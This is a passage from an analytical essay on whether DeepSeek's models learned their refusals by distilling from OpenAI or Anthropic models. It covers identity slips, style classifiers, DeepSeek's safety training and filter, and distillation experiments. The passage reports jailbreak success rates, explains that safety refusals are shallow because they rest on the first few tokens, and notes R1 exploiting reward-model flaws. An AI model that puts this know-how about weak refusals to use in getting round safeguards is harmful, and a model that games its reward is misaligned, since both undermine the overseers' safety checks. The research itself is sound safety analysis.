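|---|---|---|
| Loose | 34% | 44% |
| Strict | 25% | 29% |
| Hard | 7% | 5% |

V3 was among the three most suspicious models, with Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no slips. R1 did about as badly as V3. The researchers suggest this is probably because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and did little extra training on identity. These results should be read with caution because the strict scores were low, most of the strict slips came from prompts that mentioned identity, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of their jailbreaks were leading or asked for role-play.

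Their other results suggest that the score mainly measures how well a developer has trained its model to give the right name. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a strict score of 28.8% before Meta fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and 8.2% afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B fell from 21.1% to zero. Fine-tuning does not change the pre-training data, so a low score does not show that the data was free of other models' text.

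Microsoft's Phi-4 is the best check, because Lee and colleagues describe it as "explicitly designed for GPT distillation", yet it did not get the highest score. It mostly answered that Microsoft had developed it, sometimes together with OpenAI, and the researchers infer that Microsoft had curated its identity data. Training can therefore remove this evidence from a model whose developer openly distils, and the evidence can also remain in a model whose developer never queried a rival.

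### How far should "I am ChatGPT" move someone?

Consider two explanations for V3's answer. Under *D*, DeepSeek deliberately trained V3 on answers it had collected from ChatGPT, in addition to whatever was on the web. Under *W*, all the ChatGPT text in V3's training came from ordinary web pages. If *N* is the observation that the model calls itself ChatGPT, then by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(W \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(N \mid W)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(W)}$$

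The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The last one gives the prior odds, which are how many times more probable *D* seemed than *W* before anyone asked the model its name.

The surveys give a rough idea of *P*(*N* | *W*). Between 26% and 35% of models misidentified themselves. That is too high as an estimate for *W*, because not all of those models named OpenAI and some had probably distilled. It may also be too low for a developer that neglected identity training, as DeepSeek seems to have done. Take 0.3 as an illustration. *P*(*N* | *D*) should be higher, since collected answers would add more mentions of ChatGPT, but not close to 1, because a developer can find and delete "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" with a simple text search. Take 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then

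$$\frac{0.6}{0.3} = 2$$

and someone who began at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or 67%. The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | *P*(*N* given *D*) | *P*(*N* given *W*) | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copier would delete the names | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| A copier would miss many of them | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 33% | 67% |
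| Web text alone seldom produces the name | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% | 89% |

The claim in the last row is hard to defend now that so many models, including Western ones, have called themselves by the wrong name. It was easier to believe in December 2024, when fewer people had checked for this.

All eight of Beyer's answers came from the same model with the same training, so the five in which V3 called itself ChatGPT are not independent evidence, and their likelihood ratios cannot be multiplied together. After the first few, further repetitions only refine the estimate of how often V3 gives that answer. That frequency could matter if deliberate distillation produced a higher rate than contamination, but identity fine-tuning affects the rate so strongly that the two would be hard to distinguish. Records of coordinated accounts like those Anthropic described have a much higher likelihood ratio,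 because web pages cannot produce them.

The effect on the inheritance claim is even smaller. Suppose someone assigns a 50% chance that the collected answers included refusals, and a 50% chance that any refusals survived later training. Raising the probability of deliberate copying from 50% to 67% then raises the probability that V3 inherited refusals in this way from 12.5% to about 17%.

The timing of V4.1-Flash's release makes its answers about its identity even harder to treat as evidence of which model it was distilled from. The most recent accusation against DeepSeek also involves the largest collection attributed to it, 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in July 2026. V4.1-Flash came out two months later, yet it usually calls itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have removed Claude's name from the data, or may not have used the data.

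### R1's prose and OpenAI's

A developer can remove another model's name more easily than its habits of phrasing, so writing style might be better evidence. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested this at Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. They trained three different classifiers to sort English text into four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI. The system names a family only if all three agree. On 200,000 new texts from those families, the classifiers failed to agree on about 1%. When they agreed, they were almost always right, with a precision of 99.88%.

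The researchers then gave 13,000 prompts to models from outside the four families.

| Model | Attributed to OpenAI | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | 74.2% | 25.7% |
| Mistral's Mixtral | 26% | 65% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | At most 0.7% | 99.3% |
| xAI's Grok-1 | 0% | 100% |

Chance cannot explain R1's result, but the precision of 99.88% applies only to text that one of the four families wrote. The classifiers had no DeepSeek category, so they could show at most that R1's prose is closer to OpenAI's than to that of the other three families. Bitton and colleagues call this a strong stylistic similarity and leave its cause open. They did not examine which features of the text produced the match.

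Phi-4 was trained on GPT-4's output, yet the classifiers matched almost none of its text to OpenAI, so training on OpenAI's text is evidently not enough to produce a match. The study does not show whether a model can match without such training, because every model it included may have had some.

A classifier trained on examples of DeepSeek's writing can tell it apart from ChatGPT's. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and it identified the right source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models differed largely in how often they used particular words. This is compatible with the Copyleaks result, because a student model could write more like its teacher than like any other model and still have recognisable habits of its own.

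V4.1-Flash usually calls itself ChatGPT, but Tian's best classifier recognised 98% of its replies as not coming from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at a threshold that wrongly rejected about a tenth of Sol's own replies. An older OpenAI model might be a closer match. Style can also change without training. When V4.1-Flash took over a conversation after four replies by Claude Sonnet 5.5, it picked up some of Claude's style, and the share of its replies that the classifier could distinguish from Claude's fell from 97% to 72%. A fair comparison of style therefore needs fresh conversations.

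### Answers that resemble a teacher's

Lee and colleagues also had a judge model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's whole answers resembled a reference model's in style, logic and content. Against GPT-4o, V3 scored 4.10, compared with 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.24 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, so the score does respond to copying, at least when the model has trained on the material used to test it.

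DeepSeek's own distilled models offer a harder check, because their teacher is known to be R1. These are Lee and colleagues' scores on mathematics problems:

| Model | Reference model | Relationship | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | OpenAI's o1-preview | Disputed | 4.68 |
| OpenAI's o1 | o1-preview | Same developer | 4.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 thinking model | o1-preview | Rival developers | 4.43 |
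| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1 | Student and teacher | 3.78 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | Student and teacher | 3.77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | o1-preview | No known direct link | 3.65 |

R1 resembled o1-preview more than OpenAI's finished o1 did, but a high similarity score may reflect ability and shared conventions as much as copying. Two models that certainly learned from R1 were far less similar to it than R1 was to o1-preview, and the Qwen one was only slightly closer to R1 than to OpenAI's model. Strong models probably write similar solutions to mathematics problems because there are only so many good ways to solve and present them.

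### Tracing a student's teacher

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from a fixed list of candidates. They found that shared runs of words were unreliable for this, and that recurring grammatical patterns, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a preposition, worked better. Their method assumes that the teacher is on the list.

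*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tested a newer method on seven real models distilled from R1. The method picked R1 out of ten candidate teachers for all seven when it could use R1's chain of thought, but its accuracy fell to zero when it had only R1's final answers. An outsider therefore could not use it to test whether R1 learned from o1, because OpenAI does not show o1's full reasoning to customers. OpenAI could try the comparison itself, since it has that reasoning and R1's weights are public.

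*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences in a student model's reasoning. Its method could, "to some extent", identify R1 rather than OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the teacher of two small DeepSeek models.

A watermark could provide stronger evidence than any of these. The provider slightly biases the model's choice of words according to a secret key, then looks for that bias in a suspected student. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on watermarked reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 distillations improved at mathematics about as much as a student trained on unwatermarked text. A provider could therefore mark its output without making it less useful to legitimate customers, and a copier would not notice from the results. A rival's model would be unlikely to show the pattern by accident, though it could pick up a little of it from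 watermarked answers posted online. The provider would have to add the watermark before the copying began.

The last three of these studies use R1, or a model distilled from it, as the teacher. DeepSeek publishes R1's reasoning and permits distillation, so researchers can check their answers. They lack that advantage when DeepSeek is the suspected student.

### From style to refusals

Knowing for certain which model's outputs DeepSeek was trained on would still not explain its refusals. The Copyleaks prompts were general requests, and a model can learn how OpenAI's models structure an explanation from their answers to harmless questions alone. Conversely, a Western model that was only used to grade DeepSeek's answers could have passed on its tendency to refuse without passing on its writing style.

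The closest example of using refusals to trace a model's training involves Alibaba's Qwen-Max. When Lee and colleagues tried to jailbreak it, the model often declined to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude. References to Claude made up 32% of its slips under the strict score, and some of its wording closely matched what Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote under similar pressure. Lee and colleagues concluded that Qwen-Max had absorbed much of Claude's safety training.

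This is better evidence than a name alone, because the refusal and the name appear in the same answer. Claude's name is also stronger evidence than ChatGPT's, since the web contained less Claude text. But the conclusion goes too far, because declining to role-play when asked about one's developer is a small part of safety behaviour, and the test did not measure whether Qwen-Max refused the same dangerous requests as Claude.

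Lee and colleagues do not make this argument about DeepSeek. To make it, a researcher could take requests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2024 models treated differently, run them on V3's open weights, and check which company's models V3 agreed with. A match would be stronger evidence if V3 also gave the same unusual reason for declining.

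## DeepSeek's own account of its data and safety training

Account records and writing style cannot show what DeepSeek did with its training data, but DeepSeek has described this itself, mainly in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, and the paper was last revised in January 2026. The papers describe safety training that DeepSeek says it carried out itself. This training could explain its models' refusals even if none were inherited from Western models.

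### What DeepSeek says about OpenAI's text

During Nature's review, DeepSeek added details about the data behind V3-Base, the pre-trained model that it had not yet taught to act as an assistant. Both V3 and R1 start from V3-Base. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that for V3-Base "we exclusively use plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data (text that a developer has a model write for training). It concedes that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek also writes that "we did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training, and that all the data in that phase came from crawling the web.

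DeepSeek thus admits web contamination in its pre-training data and denies deliberate copying at that stage. Its statement does not cover the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned V3-Base into V3 and R1, where copied refusals would have had the most effect.

The wording is also loose about pre-training itself, because a collection of ChatGPT conversations posted online and crawled by DeepSeek would still count as web data. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave DeepSeek zero in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* for explaining how it acquires data. One reason was that DeepSeek does not separate its own crawling from its use of existing public datasets. The centre also quotes a DeepSeek policy page that mentions proprietary datasets licensed from third parties. That is hard to reconcile with "exclusively", unless the e-books were licensed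 or the page describes other models.

DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This statement does cover the later training stages, but only for reasoning and only for OpenAI. It would still be true if, for example, DeepSeek had used Claude to label unsafe answers.

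### Did DeepSeek admit to using external data?

On 16 April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek itself had described using external data to improve R1. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), he added that DeepSeek's researchers had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. He cited the January 2026 version of the R1 paper for both claims.

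The paper does describe a few thousand examples, but with a different origin. They are R1's "cold-start" data, which showed the model how to lay out its reasoning before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says it took reasoning written by an earlier experimental model, R1-Zero, kept only readable examples with correct answers, and used V3 to tidy them up. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, an unnamed "LLM" rewrote further examples in the same way, and people checked the results. The passage does not mention any accounts with a rival.

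DeepSeek's account has a real gap because it does not name the model. It may well have been V3, which DeepSeek names for a similar job in the same passage, but DeepSeek does not confirm this. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Stanford CRFM, was even vaguer. It listed "directly prompting models" among the methods DeepSeek had explored, without naming any of the models. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that one of them was OpenAI's, but Mahmood presented this as something DeepSeek had described, which it had not. DeepSeek did take questions from public datasets, textbooks and programming contests, but that is different from using a rival model's answers.

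### Did R1 need another model's reasoning?

R1-Zero is DeepSeek's best evidence that its models did not learn to reason by copying other models' solutions. DeepSeek trained it from V3-Base using reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning first. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had used the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, so if DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1-Zero reached almost the same level without copying anyone's worked solutions after pre-training.

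V3-Base could still have been trained on reasoning models' output from the web. To test this, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on the same contest, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach reasoning to a model that was never trained on o1's output. But 22.3% is far below R1's score, so the test does not rule out that text from other models helped V3-Base.

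Outside researchers have mostly found DeepSeek's rebuttal plausible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that DeepSeek's training method probably works without those examples.

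Tunstall's argument is about what DeepSeek needed to do, but a company may take a shortcut it doesn't need. DeepSeek's own results show why distillation is tempting. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on the AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's answers. Whether Tunstall is right matters little for refusals, because R1-Zero's rewards had nothing to do with safety.

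### Where V3 could have learned to refuse

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the reasoning examples came from an internal version of R1 and from specialist models trained with its help. For other material, such as creative writing, role-play and simple questions, the older DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them. If those answers included refusals, V3 learned them from V2.5. V2.5 could have learned its refusals from ChatGPT's text, in which case the copying happened a generation earlier than V3's accusers assume.

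In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model judges answers against written principles. DeepSeek therefore took part of its approach to safety from a Western developer, but it took a published technique and, by its own account, used V3 as the judge. A Western judge would have added little, because V3 graded safety about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the safety portion of RewardBench, a test of how well models grade answers, V3 scored 89.5 when it voted several times on each answer, compared with 88.1 for the best GPT-4o version and 91.1 for the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet version.

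### R1's four stages

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages after pre-training:

| Stage | Training material | Could refusals enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Thousands of reasoning examples | Unlikely, because DeepSeek kept only correct solutions |
| First reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code, science and logic problems | Unlikely, because no reward concerned safety |
| Fine-tuning | 804,745 examples | Yes, through examples reused from V3 |
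| Second reinforcement learning | Reasoning problems, plus general and safety prompts | Yes, through a safety reward model |

For the fine-tuning stage, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base instead of continuing from the model it had just trained. The first two stages therefore affected R1 only through the examples that the trained model generated, about 600,000 correct solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other examples and later used the whole set to train the small models it distilled from R1.

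Many of the non-reasoning examples came from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek lists writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about the model's own identity. Reusing the identity examples would explain why R1 was about as unreliable as V3 at giving its own name. Refusals could have carried over in the same way, though DeepSeek does not list them. General material made up 22% of the set, and mathematics and code 75%.

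### The safety reward model

The last stage contains the clearest in-house source of refusals. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, had each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under what it calls "predefined safety guidelines", and trained a reward model on the labels. R1 then answered questions from a set of 12,000 about harmful subjects, and the reward model scored each reply, including the chain of thought.

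DeepSeek's algorithm turns the scores into a training signal by comparing several answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their scores. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose R1 writes 16 replies to the nerve-agent request, refusing in four and complying in twelve, and the reward model gives 1 to a refusal and 0 to compliance. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about +1.7 for each refusal and −0.6 for each compliant answer.

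If all 16 replies comply and all score 0, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. Real scores vary more than this, but the model still has to produce some safe answers before the reward can make them more likely. R1's first refusals could have come from V3's fine-tuning data or from ChatGPT's refusals on the web. In that case both explanations would be partly right, because other models would have supplied some early refusals and DeepSeek's reward would have determined which ones R1 kept.

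This safety training was probably short. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400, because with more steps the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model. If each step used 32 questions, as in the first reinforcement learning stage, the 400 steps covered 12,800 questions. Roughly 1,000 to 2,000 of those would have been safety questions, depending on the mix.

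DeepSeek does not say who applied the 106,000 labels or which models wrote the answers. It does name V3 as the judge for the corresponding helpfulness data. If human annotators applied the safety labels, the reward model reflects DeepSeek's guidelines as its staff understood them. If GPT-4o or Claude applied them, part of the standard of safety used to train R1 came from a Western developer, even though R1 never copied a refusal from one. DeepSeek's published tests show it was willing to use an American model as a safety judge.

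### The filter and DeepSeek's own scores

DeepSeek's hosted service adds what the company calls a risk control system. After each exchange, the system checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with eleven safety rules, and the service keeps or withdraws the reply based on V3's output.

Some of the rules, such as those against helping with weapons, drugs or hacking, would fit any large developer's policy. Others are more local, requiring that replies comply with local policies and laws, do not teach people to get around network restrictions, and do not predict earthquakes or stock-market crashes within the next six months. DeepSeek is unlikely to have copied these local rules from ChatGPT, but they apply only to the filter.

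To measure safety, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 categories of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused. Replies that explained the risks counted as safe, so "refused" here means a flat or irrelevant refusal. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks drawn from 2,232 templates.

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe with jailbreaks | Refused with jailbreaks |
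|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

R1 refused 27.3% of the ordinary questions with the filter on and 5.6% with it off. The filter therefore accounted for about four fifths of the flat refusals a user of the service would have seen on this test.

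Without the filter, R1 refused far less often than either OpenAI model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the OpenAI figures include any filters that OpenAI runs, but it gives no sign that R1 picked up the OpenAI models' tendency to refuse. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak result on HarmBench, a public safety test, to copyright questions, where R1 supplied song lyrics that it should have withheld. If R1 had copied all of a more cautious model's refusals, it should have learned to withhold lyrics too.

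R1 was also less safe than V3, though both started from V3-Base and R1 had a dedicated safety stage. The share of unsafe responses rose from 17.3% to 28.9% on questions about illegal activity and from 17.5% to 32.5% on harmful behaviour, but barely changed on discrimination. Reasoning training may have weakened any refusals V3 had, whatever their source, faster than 400 steps of mixed training could restore them. DeepSeek nonetheless writes that R1 handles questions about illegal activity exceptionally well, which is true only with the filter. Overall, it rates the safety of the model alone as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. Outside testers have since tested the weights themselves and reported worse results.

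For these tests, DeepSeek put its own harmful questions to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it had a set of Western refusals by 2025. It says o1 was hard to reach from mainland China, yet it had enough access to get o1's results on questions it wrote itself. Claude 3.7 came out after the original R1, so R1 could not have been trained on its answers. Later models could have been, but DeepSeek describes only evaluation, which is a normal reason to send dangerous prompts to a rival's model. DeepSeek had already said in the V3 report that it tested closed models through their APIs. Some of the DeepSeek accounts that OpenAI detected may have been used for this testing.

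### V4's teachers

Distillation was a central step in training V4, with DeepSeek's own models as the teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a process much like the one for V3.2. DeepSeek first trains specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, each through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For V4, it then replaced V3.2's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists into one student.

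Training pulls the student's probabilities towards those of the specialists. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, q_i\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, q_i\right) = \sum_{a} p_\theta(a)\log\frac{p_\theta(a)}{q_i(a)}$$

where *q*ᵢ holds the probabilities of teacher *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that teacher, and the second sum runs over every possible next token *a*. Suppose the student would begin its reply to the nerve-agent request with "First" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, and a cautious teacher has the opposite preference. The divergence is then about 1.8, and it falls to zero as the two come to agree. Because the student writes the text itself, a teacher can also correct it after it has started to comply.

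This method practically rules out ChatGPT and Claude as direct teachers at this stage. It uses the teacher's probability for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, which DeepSeek computes from the teacher's weights and internal states. DeepSeek can do that only with models whose files it holds, and it describes the teachers as its own domain experts. Text from a Western model could still have influenced V4 indirectly, if DeepSeek used it earlier to fine-tune one of those experts.

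DeepSeek also changed how it grades answers that no simple rule can check. V4 itself scores these answers against written criteria, after training on what DeepSeek calls a minimal set of human annotations. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of having Claude do this kind of grading. Both accounts could be true if, for instance, Claude's grades helped to train V4 as a grader.

V4's pre-training data builds on V3's, so it may include some of the same ChatGPT text. DeepSeek says it now filters out mass-produced machine-written pages because too much of such text can degrade a model. The filter would reduce the amount of ChatGPT text from the web but not eliminate it, since a single ChatGPT answer pasted into a forum does not look mass-produced.

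### How much of this can outsiders check?

The R1 paper's referees saw more than the public has. One of them, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" during the review (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). In the paper, DeepSeek says it attached its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data for the reviewers and is releasing the data to the public, but the January 2026 version still has "xxx" in place of the web address. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* presents an academic critique of the Nature paper's opaque account of its training data and its limited safety testing.

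So we have mainly DeepSeek's word that the 106,000 labelled answers exist. The claim is believable because any company with a public chatbot in China needs safety data, and because DeepSeek published unflattering figures alongside it. If the claim is true, DeepSeek had its own means of teaching R1 to refuse, which could explain R1's refusals without inheritance from another model.

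## Experiments that train a student on a teacher's refusals

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of another model's refusals, if any, its models trained on. Researchers have studied the effects of such training by training a student on a teacher's replies to harmful requests and then testing it on new ones. These experiments address the last two parts of the inheritance claim, that a teacher's outputs carry safety behaviour into the student and that this behaviour survives later training. The students have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion.

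### Early copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, many developers believed they could reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning a small open model on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Its main dataset, built without querying ChatGPT, held about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers.

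The students copied ChatGPT's style much better than its ability. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

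Gudibande and colleagues report that students trained on more ChatGPT text not only picked up its style but also wrote less toxic prose and learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. They measured toxicity by having the models continue a passage, which is weak evidence of how the models would handle requests for dangerous help. The finding is still plausible, because a small model needs no extra knowledge to decline a request.

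Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many examples it takes to teach a model to refuse. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. They checked 50 of one model's replies to malicious instructions by hand and found 44 unsafe, so learning from an OpenAI model had evidently not made it cautious.

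They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to 2,000 harmful prompts, most of which it refused, and added between 100 and 2,000 of these replies to the training data. Adding 100 replies began to lower harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially without a clear loss of ability. Meta found something similar with safe replies written by people. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected only a few thousand of these before switching to reinforcement learning, because the model was already generalising from them.

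Like V3-Base, Bianchi's student models were pre-trained but had no earlier safety training, so a few hundred refusals did not have to override any. Bianchi and colleagues say they do not know whether a larger model would need more examples.

### Students that became less safe

Results are worse when the student already refuses harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The teacher's own answers were unsafe 3.1% of the time.

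| Student | Unsafe before training | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's small rise could be chance, but the other two rises are not. A larger student, Gemma 3 12B, also got worse, by almost 7 percentage points.

The researchers blame part of the damage on the teacher's more sophisticated replies. About a third were what they call boundary examples, such as a careful discussion of controversial history or a role-play that stays within limits. These replies are safe, but in each one the student sees a harmful-looking prompt followed by a cooperative answer. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, two of the three students ended up safer than before training. The other likely cause is forgetting, in which narrow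 fine-tuning overwrites what the student had already learned. All three students also lost 5 to 8 points on a mathematics test.

A student model can copy a cautious teacher and end up much less cautious. A DeepSeek model that answers harmful requests ChatGPT refuses may therefore still have trained on ChatGPT's refusals, which makes it harder to infer its training data from its behaviour.

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhang, Loye and colleagues ran a related experiment with R1 as the teacher. They put 200 harmful questions into 20 jailbreak templates, kept 1,000 replies that a safety classifier had approved, and added 100 harmless examples. One of their students was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They tested it on 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and with two automated jailbreak methods, and on 150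 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Replies used for training | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, stronger jailbreak | Unsafe, average of all three tests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 66% | 63.3% | 0.8% |
| R1's ordinary safe replies | 20% | 54% | 38.0% | 2.7% |
| R1's replies under a strict safety prompt | 4% | 12% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o's replies with brief reasoning about safety | 4% | 16% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
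| One fixed refusal without reasoning | 62% | 64% | 63.3% | 10.0% |

R1's ordinary replies helped far less than the strict ones because, in many of them, the chain of thought rejected the harmful request but was inconclusive about whether to play the character specified in the jailbreak. The classifier kept these replies, and its filtering raised their share of the data from 33% to 66%. In a smaller test, removing them and replies with other risky patterns cut the student's unsafe answers from 45% to 21%.

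The GPT-4o experiment is the closest of these to what DeepSeek's accusers allege, since only about 1,000 replies from an OpenAI model were enough to train a DeepSeek model to refuse. But the researchers had deliberately asked GPT-4o to assess each request for harm.

The fixed refusal produced the oddest result. This student kept answering harmful requests as before but refused more harmless ones. The same sentence worked on Qwen3 14B, where the average fell from 60% to 1.3%. How much a student gains from copied refusals evidently depends on its earlier training as well as on the teacher.

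### Why copied refusals can be shallow

A refusal is shallow if it depends mostly on the first few words of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares models before and after safety training and finds that their token probabilities differ most at the very start of the answer. The paper also finds that models without safety training look much safer when forced to begin with a phrase such as "I cannot". This happens because training on ordinary text already makes them likely to continue such an opening as a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes this shallowness as a known property of current models.

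*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. People tend to refuse at the start of a reply, so the training examples have refusals there too. Many training methods penalise large changes to the model, which favours changing only a few tokens. And each token depends on the ones before it, so a change at the start has the largest effect.

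The loss function for copied text shows how this works. Suppose a refusal is 20 tokens long, and the student gives the first one a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.9. The loss is

$$-\ln 0.05 + 19 \times (-\ln 0.9) \approx 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0$$

so the first token accounts for 60% of it. Once the student has learned to begin with "I'm sorry", there is little left to correct.

The student may also learn a general inclination to refuse without learning where the teacher draws the line. Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, separate the two mathematically. Let *R* be the probability that a model answers an ordinary request and *S* the probability that it refuses a harmful one. In their model,

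$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} + \ln\frac{S}{1-S} = K$$

where *K* measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. Take a student that answers 95% of ordinary requests and refuses 80% of harmful ones, which gives a *K* of about 4.3. If copied refusals only make it more inclined to refuse, *K* stays the same, and raising *S* to 95% lowers *R* to 80%. To refuse 95% of harmful requests and still answer 95% of ordinary ones, it would need a *K* of about 5.9.

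Du and colleagues did not run a distillation experiment, but their equation fits published data from work in which researchers varied a model's refusal threshold. The equation helps to explain why refusals alone make poor training data. If every harmful-sounding prompt in the data gets a refusal, the student can lower its loss by reacting to alarming words. To learn which prompts to refuse and which to answer, it would need similar prompts that the teacher answered. The most common kinds of harmful request will also dominate the data, while the rare, ambiguous ones that would show where the teacher starts refusing may hardly appear.

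### Testing for more than the opening words

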